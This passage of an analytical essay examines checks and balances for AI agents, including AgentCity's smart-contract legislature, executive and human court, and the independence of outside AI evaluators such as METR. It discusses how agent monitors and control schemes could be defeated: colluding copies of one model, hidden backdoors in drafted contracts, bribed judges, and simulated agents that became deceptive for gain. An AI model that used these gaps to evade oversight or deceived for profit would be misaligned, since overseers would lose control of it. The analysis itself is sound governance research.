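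Dividing tasks also takes time. Drexler thinks his model suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be better for quick, narrow tasks such as driving. Coding falls in between. An agent repairing a website may guess, test and revise dozens of times in an hour, and it would lose most of its speed if a person had to choose among plans at every step. A sensible compromise would let the agent work freely in an isolated copy of the website and require separate approval before the new version goes online.

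None of this restrains a developer who prefers to build one powerful agent that does everything. Drexler acknowledges that safety would also depend on making catastrophic goals impossible to achieve, which may require a degree of human coordination that is hard to get.

### Overseers with different mandates

Public bodies could combine rivalry with divided powers by running their own AI systems. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that governments will need systems with distinct values, such as transparency, equity and due process, to check the AI used by companies and by other parts of government. Companies' systems would check the government's in return, and people would still hold some roles. Evans and colleagues do not propose a legislature, an executive and a court made up of agents, but they invoke the same principle that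 nobody should regulate themselves.

In one of their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring software for disparate impact, where an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The department's system might run 10,000 past applications through the software and find that it shortlists 30% of the men and 21% of the women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, and a common rule of thumb in American employment law treats anything below 80% as a warning sign. The company would then have to show that its criteria predict who does the job well.

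In another example, a court's AI judges whether an executive agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. This is much harder, because no ratio can show whether a defendant had a fair chance to challenge a score. A mandate to examine "due process" gives the system a subject, but people would still have to decide what due process requires.

Evans and colleagues think institutions are necessary because the usual way of training AI with human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child, and can't scale to billions of agents. They also cite their own research on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose written reasoning often resembled a debate among several viewpoints. Encouraging the debate made the answers more accurate. This is good evidence that disagreement helps a model solve problems, but it is little evidence about oversight, because all the viewpoints in one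 model's reasoning serve the same task, whereas an employer and a labour inspector want different things. Nobody has yet tested the proposed institutions.

The proposal also differs from Brin's on whether identity matters. Evans and colleagues compare their institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles, whoever fills them. But identity matters in real courts too, since a judge may not hear her brother's case. If the labour department licensed its auditing AI from the company that supplied the hiring software, both systems might have learned the same prejudice from the same training data. The department would therefore need to know which model it was using as well as which role it had assigned.

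## The case for a legislature, an executive and a court among AI agents

Evans and colleagues would use AI systems inside existing public bodies. A more ambitious proposal would give AI agents a government of their own, in which agents write the rules, software enforces them and people act as the court. The most detailed version comes from the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain for AI agents. The foundation has a commercial interest in the idea because its early design runs on its own token, $NETX.

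### The logic monopoly

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects that current AI agents often make their own plans, carry them out and judge the results, an arrangement Ruan calls a "logic monopoly". The problem is much the same as when one contractor designs a bridge, builds it and signs the safety certificate, because nobody else has a chance to catch a mistake.

A month later, *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) applied the term to a whole society of agents. Agents may check one another's work, but this offers little reassurance if their owners can't see which rules the agents follow or who caused a failure.

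The problem is worst when agents have different owners. A travel company's agent might hire a translation agent owned by a firm in another country, and the translation agent might then hire a third. In Drexler's model, the charity could freeze the booking agent's card because it controlled the whole system. When ownership is split, no owner can inspect the other owners' agents or give them orders. Ruan and Zhang therefore want the rules kept somewhere neutral, where every owner can read them and nobody can secretly change them.

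Ruan also cites a simulated economy called La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and built up wealth 234% faster than honest ones. Agents will probably keep cheating if it pays that well, so the NetX design is meant to make cheating expensive for their owners.

### The three branches

A smart contract is a program that carries out its terms automatically when its conditions are met. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. For example, a smart contract might hold a buyer's money and release it when the seller delivers a file. Ruan and Zhang treat such contracts as the law of the agent society.

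Agents form the legislature. They propose ways to divide up a job, debate them and vote, and the winning plan becomes a smart contract. Software forms the executive, which assigns the tasks, holds the money and blocks any step the contract doesn't allow. People form the court. Every agent has a registered human owner, and the court punishes the owner if the agent breaks the rules.

The design relies on smart contracts because a programmer can read one and work out what it will do, whereas nobody can reliably tell why a language model did something. People can therefore check what the agents agreed to without trusting the agents' account of it.

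Calling the executive "software" is a little misleading, because agents still do most of the work. The contract shows who does which task and when money moves, but not how an agent reached its result.

### One job, from request to dispute

Suppose a hotel chain wants agents to sort 20,000 guest reviews by complaint and write a report. It deposits $1,000 in a smart contract. An agent proposes three tasks: putting the reviews into one format, labeling each review, and writing the report. At least five agents must sponsor this proposal before it goes to debate.

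One of the platform's own "clerk" agents publishes data on agents' past performance. The agents take a straw poll, argue for up to three rounds and then rank all the proposed plans. Each agent has one vote, regardless of its wealth or reputation, and at least 60% of agents must take part. The plan that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software checks that the plan stays within budget, calls for skills that agents have, puts the tasks in a workable order and respects the separation between branches. Another clerk then fills in a template to turn the plan into a contract.

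Agents then bid for each task. By default, quality makes up 60% of a bid's score and price 40%. Quality is the agent's reputation multiplied by how well its skills match the task, and price is the share of the budget the bid would save. Suppose a labelling task has a budget of $400 and two bidders, each with a skill match of 0.9. An established agent with a reputation of 0.8 bids $300 and scores 0.532. A newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 bids $200 and scores 0.47. The newcomer would have to bid less than $138 to win.

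The winner's owner puts down a deposit, which the court can confiscate. When the agent finishes, it must file a digital fingerprint of its log before anyone assesses the work, so that it can't rewrite the log later. The check depends on the task. Software can verify the reformatting exactly. For the labels, three agents do the same work and two must agree. A person reads the report.

If the labelling agent starts looking up unfamiliar words and makes a 41st tool call, software freezes it, because the default limit is 40 calls per task. The software also freezes an agent that exceeds 120 messages on one task or whose behaviour is more than two standard deviations from its usual pattern. Three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop, or six if the agent has a perfect reputation.

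Only the court, a panel of at least five people, can lift the freeze. Ruan and Zhang recommend seven members. Nobody may judge a case that involves their own agent. If the log shows that the agent was only looking up words, the panel lets it continue. If the agent was copying guests' names to sell them, the owner loses some of the deposit and the agent's reputation falls.

The default limits look too strict for serious work. A coding agent can easily make 40 tool calls during a routine repair. Ruan and Zhang also claim a 2.28% false-alarm rate for unusual behaviour, assuming that deviations follow a bell curve. At that rate, 1,000 harmless readings would produce about 23 freezes, and somebody would have to review each one.

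### Who may change which rules

Ruan and Zhang let people set the "constitutional" parameters and leave the "operational" ones to the agents.

| Setting | Who sets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum turnout for a vote | People | 60% |
| Weight of quality and price in a bid | People | 60% and 40% |
| Limits that trigger a freeze | People | 40 tool calls, 120 messages or two standard deviations |
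| Minimum deposits | People | About $2.50 to register an agent in the prototype |
| How quickly reputation changes | People | 0.9 in the example below |
| Budget and deadline for each task | Agents | Varies by job |
| Quality threshold for each task | Agents | Varies by job |

Ruan and Zhang say that agents control what work gets done but not the rules by which others evaluate them. This isn't quite true, because the agents' contract sets a quality threshold and specifies how to check each task. The agents could decide that agreement between two agents is enough for the hotel report, when a person ought to read it. People should set a minimum standard for both the threshold and the method of checking.

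### Reputation and deposits

An agent's reputation runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. After each job, the system updates it with this formula:

new reputation = λ × old reputation + (1 − λ) × score for the latest job

People choose λ, which determines how much the past counts. If λ is 0.9, an agent with a perfect score on its first job moves from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Ten perfect jobs take it to about 0.83. If it then scores 0 on the eleventh, it drops to about 0.74, and four more perfect jobs restore what it lost.

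That is a mild penalty for fraud. The formula also ignores the size of a job, so an agent could build its reputation on ten $5 jobs and then cheat on a $50,000 one. A lower λ would increase the penalty for a failure but also let the agent recover faster. With λ at 0.5, the same failure would cut the agent's reputation from nearly 1 to 0.5, but three perfect jobs would bring it back to about 0.94.

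Deterrence therefore depends mostly on deposits. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that, at the prototype's settings, deposits deter an owner only from cheating that would gain less than about ten cents. They calculate that protecting a $100,000 job would require a deposit of about $376,000. The deposit has to exceed the value of the job because the system would catch only about 80% of cheats and confiscate a third of the deposit from those it caught.

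Honest owners get the deposit back. Tying it up for a day would cost them about $103 if they could otherwise earn 10% a year on it. But few small owners have $376,000 to spare, so the most valuable jobs may go to a handful of large firms.

### The missing results

*AgentCity* reports results only from a pilot with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the planned experiment was feasible. In the main experiment, 200 agents would share a limited pool of resources and try to complete 250 tasks over 200 rounds. The researchers would run it ten times under each of four arrangements. The first has no rules, the second puts rules in the agents' written instructions, and the third enforces them through smart contracts. The fourth adds financial incentives and a court.

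Halfway through, the researchers would add 15 hostile agents (including five that vote as a bloc), remove 20 agents with good reputations, and declare that one finished stage of the project had failed its quality check. They predict that agents will complete more than 80% of the stages under the full system and fewer than 40% without rules.

Even good results would leave the court untested, because a program with fixed decision rules would stand in for the human judges. The five conspirators would also submit identical rankings, which is the easiest kind of collusion to spot. With ten runs of each arrangement, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences.

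The full system would probably do better than no rules at all, so it is more useful to compare smart contracts with written instructions, which are much cheaper. If agents obey written instructions nearly as well, most of the blockchain machinery is unnecessary inside a single company. It might still be worth having between companies that don't trust one another.

### Chang's three-part framework

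*A Three-Branch Checks-and-Balances Framework* (Chang, 2025) applies a similar division to a single piece of text. A language model acts as the executive and writes the text. A second system, DIKE, acts as the legislature and sets ethical limits. A third, ERIS, acts as the court and generates arguments that DIKE has misjudged the case or the culture it comes from.

Chang worries that training a model to behave well can damage its other abilities, so he leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), which describes the same three branches, adds that ERIS can judge each case on its merits instead of applying an average of many people's preferences.

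DIKE places a text on a scale of seven levels, such as one from despair to joy. An administrator decides which levels are acceptable. If the text falls outside them, DIKE proposes changes and ERIS challenges them in a debate. The debate starts at a "contentiousness" of 90%, which falls by a sixth each round until it drops below 10%. There are 12 rounds of rebuttals before the closing remarks. If DIKE and ERIS still disagree, human moderators decide.

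A judge in a real court doesn't tell the defence lawyer to become more agreeable as the trial goes on. When DIKE and ERIS agree at the end, they may be following the instruction to make peace, whatever the merits of the case.

In one of Chang's examples, a writer complains that immigrants are "flooding" the country and "stealing jobs". The revision keeps the writer's figure of 500,000 illegal entries but adds that immigration brings "both challenges and opportunities", though the writer had said nothing about opportunities. ERIS is supposed to prevent this kind of overreach, but the example includes no argument from ERIS.

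The experiments used love letters because GPT-4 and Gemini refused to process hate speech. GPT-4 rewrote 54 letters at each emotional level, and DIKE learned from the results. On 24 other letters, DIKE classified the emotional level 11.3 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4 did without that preparation, a difference of fewer than three letters. GPT-4 also helped set the correct answers, along with Gemini and five students.

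The result suggests that DIKE may be a decent classifier. It doesn't show that arguing with ERIS, the part that resembles checks and balances, improves DIKE's decisions. Chang's earlier version, *Integrating Emotional and Linguistic Models for Ethical Compliance in Large Language Models* (2024), had no separate experiment on correcting text either, and offered two rewritten letters instead.

### What Montesquieu and Madison thought made checks work

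Montesquieu, the French philosopher who wrote *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), feared that a ruler who both made and enforced the laws could write tyrannical ones and enforce them tyrannically. He wanted different people to hold these powers and to be able to stop one another. Under his plan, the executive could veto laws. The legislature had one chamber for the nobles and one for the people, and each could reject the other's proposals.

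Madison developed these ideas in the *Federalist*, a series of essays defending the proposed American constitution. In Federalist 47 he argued that Montesquieu never wanted the branches completely separate, since a president with no part in lawmaking couldn't veto a law. He saw danger when the same people held the whole power of two branches. In Federalist 48 he warned that written limits were only "parchment barriers". Pennsylvania's legislature, for example, had repeatedly ignored the limits in the state's constitution.

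In Federalist 51, Madison proposed that members of each branch have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others or setting their pay. He also wanted them to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote. He expected a senator to defend the Senate's powers because the senator's own importance depended on them.

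AgentCity does best at providing the means to resist. A smart contract is much stronger than a rule on paper, because software will reject a plan that exceeds its budget however many agents vote for it. Ruan and Zhang claim that the system makes unconstitutional legislation impossible, but the software checks only a few things that a program can measure. A plan to post thousands of fake reviews of a rival hotel would pass if it were cheap, feasible and well organised.

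Contracts are also less transparent than the design assumes. The clerk that drafts them could insert a hidden instruction, and the human reviewers would be required to have only a computer science degree and ten hours of training. Ruan and Zhang estimate that if an attacker controlled both the clerk and the software it uses, a well-hidden backdoor would pass every check 50% to 70% of the time. They call this risk unacceptable for critical infrastructure.

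The design only partly achieves separate appointment. The agents belong to different owners, which is a strength, but the same agents can vote on a plan and then bid to carry it out. An agent could vote for a generous labelling budget and then apply for the labelling work. This is close to what Montesquieu feared, even though the contracts formally separate making rules from carrying them out. A simple fix would bar agents from bidding on jobs whose rules they voted on. The platform also supplies all the clerks, and the design assumes that they are honest.

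Motive is the hardest condition to meet. The program that counts tool calls doesn't need a motive, but anyone who has to use judgment does, and the design relies on money to provide it. Owners who might lose a deposit have good reason to control their agents, but little reason to defend the legislature against the executive or to protect the public. If every hotel-booking agent obeys a profit-seeking owner, the agents might settle on high prices together, and none of the owners would complain. Ruan's earlier paper lists this sort of outcome among the main dangers of agent economies, so it is a serious objection to the later paper's central claim that agents accountable to mostly reasonable owners will serve people's interests as a group.

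The judges' incentives also need improvement. On a $100,000 job with seven judges, each would deposit about $14,300, which the others could confiscate for misconduct. Bribing five of them would cost at least $71,000, and Ruan and Zhang conclude that bribery would be unprofitable. But they calculate the owner's deposit on the assumption that a cheat could take the full $100,000, and that cheat would still have $29,000 after paying the bribes.

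The court's income creates another problem. In the paper's example of a mature economy, the treasury takes in about $51,000 a month, including $31,000 from confiscated deposits, and spends nearly $99,000. The judges authorise that spending and draw their fees from the same treasury. Their fees don't depend on the verdict, but if the court is short of money and funded largely by penalties, they may start to find more defendants guilty.

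### When one model runs every branch

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that American politicians mostly compete as parties rather than as branches. Madison had expected senators to defend the Senate and presidents to defend the presidency, but political parties changed that. Congress and the president check each other vigorously when they belong to different parties, but the checks weaken and may almost disappear when one party controls both, even though the Constitution hasn't changed.

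Agents that all run on one company's model could fail to check each other, even if they have different owners, much like branches of government controlled by one party. Politicians go easy on their allies because they want the same things, whereas copies of a model may approve each other's work because they all overlook the same flaw. Copies could also share an aim that nobody intended, which would be closer to party loyalty.

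Ruan and Zhang account for the shared flaws. In their example, three agents check a piece of work, and each has a 50% chance of noticing a subtle fault. If the agents' errors are independent, the chance that at least one notices it is 87.5%. If all three make the same errors, the chance falls to 50%. Allowing for some collusion would raise the required deposit on the $100,000 job from about $376,000 to $631,000.

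Even the 87.5% looks too high. It is the chance that at least one agent notices a fault, but under the paper's voting rule two agents can approve work over the third's objection. If each agent independently has a 50% chance of noticing the fault, the chance that at least two notice it is also 50%, so three agents would do no better than one. A better rule would send the work to a person whenever any agent objects.

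To guard against shared flaws, *AgentCity* proposes that agents checking the same work run on different developers' models, and that the monitor for unusual behaviour combine software from two suppliers. This should help, although different companies' models still share some errors. The requirement would be hard to enforce, because no major developer yet offers cryptographic proof of a model's integrity, and an owner could misreport which model an agent uses. The planned experiment may not test the idea well. The main text describes using one primary model and trying a second on some runs, while an appendix describes a mix of three.

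Using several companies' models makes the branches more separate, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to object. Chang addresses this by telling one system, ERIS, to argue the other side. Assigned roles can work, since lawyers often argue well for clients they dislike. But opposing lawyers usually come from different firms, and their income and reputation depend on arguing well, whereas ERIS has nothing comparable at stake.

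Parliaments have found a practical way to meet both conditions. In Britain, an opposition politician chairs the committee that examines government spending, because the opposition gains when the committee finds waste. An agent society could do something similar by having a competing developer's model investigate cases for the court, and paying that developer for each fault the model proves. This could work between companies, but it would be harder inside a single company, where the same managers would choose the models, write the constitution and appoint the judges.

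## Can auditors stay independent of the companies they audit?

A company that hires its own auditor has much the same advantage as managers who appoint their own judges. Nearly every industry allows it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. An auditor hired this way can still be honest, but it may lose the client as a result. Experience in accounting, credit ratings and pollution control shows roughly how often auditors give in to this pressure and what helps them resist it.

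### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000, Enron paid the firm about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Refusing to approve Enron's accounts would have put both sources of income at risk. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron's collapse cost thousands of people their jobs and pensions.

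The consulting fees doubled the amount at stake, and consulting also gives a company a quiet way to punish a difficult auditor. A company that fires its auditor has to explain itself to shareholders, who may wonder what the auditor found, but it can cancel a consulting contract without anybody outside noticing. The auditor may also end up checking systems that its own consultants designed.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars accounting firms from selling their audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires the auditor and sets its fee. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over to a colleague after five years. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm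 within the past year. The Act also created a board to oversee auditors.

The company still pays its auditor, however, and can keep the same firm for decades as long as the partners change. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of requiring companies to change firms regularly. Congress didn't adopt the idea.

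### Credit rating agencies before 2008

A credit rating agency grades debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities and sold investors the right to the repayments. Many pension funds and insurers could hold only highly rated securities, so a bank needed the top grade, AAA, for as much of each bundle as possible. The bank paid for the rating, and it could show the same bundle to several agencies, ask each for a provisional view and hire the most generous. An agency that was pessimistic about house prices would lose the fee to a more optimistic competitor.

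Moody's later downgraded most of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Some of this was honest error, because the agencies' models underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the fees mattered too. In one, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at the same agency that assessed CDOs (securities built from bundles of debt). The team monitoring existing securities was more accurate than the team handling new business, and the gap between their assessments predicted later downgrades.

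In the other study, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their ratings upfront. An agency could then earn something for an opinion the bank didn't like, but the bank could still go elsewhere next time. The FRONTIER Act's ban on result-based fees for annual auditors has the same weakness.

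### The Gujarat experiment

Enron and the rating agencies are cautionary tales, but it is hard to tell from either how much a different arrangement would have helped. The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo and colleagues conducted with the pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the regulator. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify any auditor who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when taking the measurements properly cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

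The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. Plants in the reformed system had to accept a randomly chosen auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

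Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, where auditors weren't expecting it. They found that the old system was badly corrupted. For fine particles in the air, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of particle readings in the narrow band just under the limit, while the engineers found only 19% there. Auditors who invented readings apparently chose numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

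Under the reformed system, that figure fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported differently in each. Auditors still cheated a little, placing 39% of particle readings at reformed plants just under the limit when the true share was 14%.

About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. That makes sense because honest reports mostly threatened the plants with the worst violations. The regulator cut off the power or threatened closure in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where it exceeded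 it by less than half. The size of the average drop is less certain than its direction, since a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together because they didn't have enough plants to test them separately. The experiment therefore can't show how much each one contributed, though some weaker evidence helps a little with that question.

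| Change | Problem it was meant to solve | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants shopped for lenient auditors | None |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Fees didn't cover the work, and plants could pay for a good result | None, though extra income by itself can't explain the results |
| Repeat checks | Nobody verified the readings | Tentative: at plants under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a recent check |
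| Bonus for accuracy | Honest auditors earned no more than dishonest ones | Fairly good: reported pollution jumped at reformed plants when the bonus began, though the timing wasn't random |

The changes probably depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, they can pick lenient ones even when the fees come from a central pool. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or share the fee with the plant.

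Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI audits are harder to check, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later with the same instrument. The Gujarat regulator also had a record of acting on bad readings, and AI developers face nothing so predictable. But the basic incentive is the same, and Gujarat's auditors made up readings despite professional rules and the threat of losing their licences, which makes it hard to argue that those safeguards are enough.

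### Who pays the AI evaluators

AI evaluators have adopted quite different rules about money.

| Evaluator | Who pays for its work | What it still gets from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors, and a few public bodies | Free use of models, and access |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier developers or their executives | Free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Usually the client, at market rates | Fees |
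| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Fees |

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Featured Research* says that the organization takes no payment for risk assessments. CNBC (2026) reports that METR investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI without payment.

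METR raised about $71 million in donor commitments in the six months to August 2026, CNBC reports, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has no Anthropic fees to lose if it offends the company, whereas Andersen risked losing $52 million a year from Enron.

METR does depend on developers for free tokens, the units of text by which they normally charge for using a model. It uses many of them in its general research and its evaluations. If a developer annoyed by a report cut off the free tokens, METR could presumably buy some with its donors' money. Its weak point is access to the company's internal systems, which it couldn't buy.

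AVERI has a similar policy. It accepts free use of models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but refuses cash, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When someone asked whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work".

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay if the field is to grow into an established industry. It generally charges market rates, but turns down work where payment depends on the result. It also refuses grants and investments from the organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a client off that client's evaluation. These rules are sensible, and the one on grants closes a loophole like the consulting fees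 Enron paid its auditor, but Apollo still wants the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised this worry with CNBC by asking what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in Anthropic and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's safeguards and models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic announced this payment and its objection to such payments together. Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because it was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

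Anthropic's fee probably matters little to a company as large as Accenture, so the arrangement may well pass Anthropic's test. The Faculty staff who run the project may care more about having it renewed. Accenture could also earn far more from helping its clients adopt Claude than from testing it. If it does, it is closer to Andersen's position than a small non-profit would be, and the evaluation fee is the wrong measure of its independence.

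### SE Gyges's case against METR

Auditors can also lose independence for reasons other than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) appeared days after Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and named METR as an example of a suitable one. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't meaningfully independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges calls Amodei's proposal so suspicious that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

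SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some staff from AI labs. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet that standard.

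Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that its staff include former employees of both companies and of Anthropic. METR began as a team inside a research centre led by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI employee. Several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on studying AI risks.

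METR had addressed parts of this before Gyges wrote. It says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Gyges's quotation comes from such a disclosure, and Gyges credits METR for its candour. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't make the evaluator more impartial.

In a statement about its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its priority was to develop methods that other evaluators could use. METR's work has changed a good deal since then. In October 2026, six of its employees began working inside Anthropic with access close to that of staff. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator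 METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), but the arrangement still depends on Anthropic's own promise.

Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority. Amodei compared them with the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and a regulator backs them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic calls the comparison imperfect. Gyges is also right, for now, that there are too few evaluators. METR is small for the several developers it covers, though $71 million should pay for more staff.

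The argument about friendships is harder to assess. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. The Gujarat results count somewhat against this, because the same auditors became much more truthful once they had a financial incentive to tell the truth. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, whereas METR's team has desks at Anthropic and some of its staff have friends in the industry.

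METR does publish unwelcome findings. Its *Updates* lists exercises in which METR looked for weaknesses in the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both. A thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published them. Friendship could still have subtler effects that a list of publications wouldn't reveal, such as a milder word in the conclusion or an extra week for the company to explain something odd. The Gujarat researchers could measure bias only because someone else repeated the auditors' readings. Until a team without METR's ties repeats some of its assessments, neither Gyges nor METR can show how much those ties matter.

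A more serious allegation has spread widely with less evidence. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares given away by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help to fund organisations that support METR. Protos says it hasn't checked the claim. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations named, wrote that the shares didn't go to Coefficient Giving. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, though the list isn't complete.

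Whether or not that claim is true, it exposes a gap in rules like METR's, because a ban on money from AI companies and their staff doesn't cover a donor whose wealth depends on a company's share price. An evaluator could close the gap by asking large donors to declare such holdings and publishing their answers.

### Bans on shares and on changing sides

Equity is the easiest tie to deal with. Someone who holds $1 million of a developer's shares has a reason not to write a report that delays its next model. Koivula and Tlaie note that former employees usually can't sell their shares until some time after leaving, so they are often in this position without having chosen it. An evaluator can keep these people away from their old employer's models, as Apollo does, and let them work on a competitor's. But a harsh report on a competitor might raise the value of their shares in the old employer.

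Job moves between evaluators and AI companies are a more difficult problem. An evaluator's next job is probably a greater threat to independence than their last one, because someone who hopes to join Anthropic has a reason to please it now, while a former employee may be glad to have left. A strict ban in both directions would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best, including METR's founder, from a field that is already short of staff. A waiting period of a year or two before evaluators may join a company they have assessed would achieve most of the benefit while excluding fewer people. Evaluation organizations would have to pay more to recruit staff on those terms.

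An evaluator could limit the influence of social ties by keeping close friends and partners of a developer's staff off the team that assesses that developer. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic already works behind an information barrier, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, and METR could use a similar separation to protect its own judgment by having colleagues with no friends at Anthropic review the team's conclusions before publication.

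### Pooled money, random assignment and public funding

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund that would choose and pay their assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. Even the smallest contribution in that range would cover several AAL-2 audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

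The fund should choose the auditors, because pooling the money achieves little if each developer still picks its own. Brundage and Anthropic have both spoken favourably of pooled funding. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, and experts told Reuters that this worries them.

A voluntary fund would also be fragile. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. Although developers compete with one another, they might all prefer lenient assessors, and they could all threaten to stop paying. A mandatory levy would remove that threat.

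How much random assignment helps depends on how many evaluators are lenient. If one of five is lenient, a developer free to choose can hire that one every time. With a lottery, the developer has a 20% chance of getting the lenient evaluator each time, and less than a 1% chance of getting it three times in a row. The lottery doesn't help if all five are lenient, which is one reason the Gujarat researchers paired it with repeat checks.

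Assigning evaluators by lottery isn't ideal for frontier AI, because few evaluators can do the work and each needs months to learn how a developer operates. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial audit and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. A three-year term might suit AI, provided the developer could not end it early and the evaluator could not serve a second term. The evaluator would then have time to learn how the developer operates, and would have no reason to please it other than a possible job there.

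Government funding is the simplest way to stop developers from paying their own evaluators, and METR already receives some. But it exposes evaluators to political pressure, because a minister can cut a budget as easily as a company can cancel a contract. A compulsory levy paid directly to an arm's-length body would be safer from both political and company pressure, though the government would still have a say in who runs that body.

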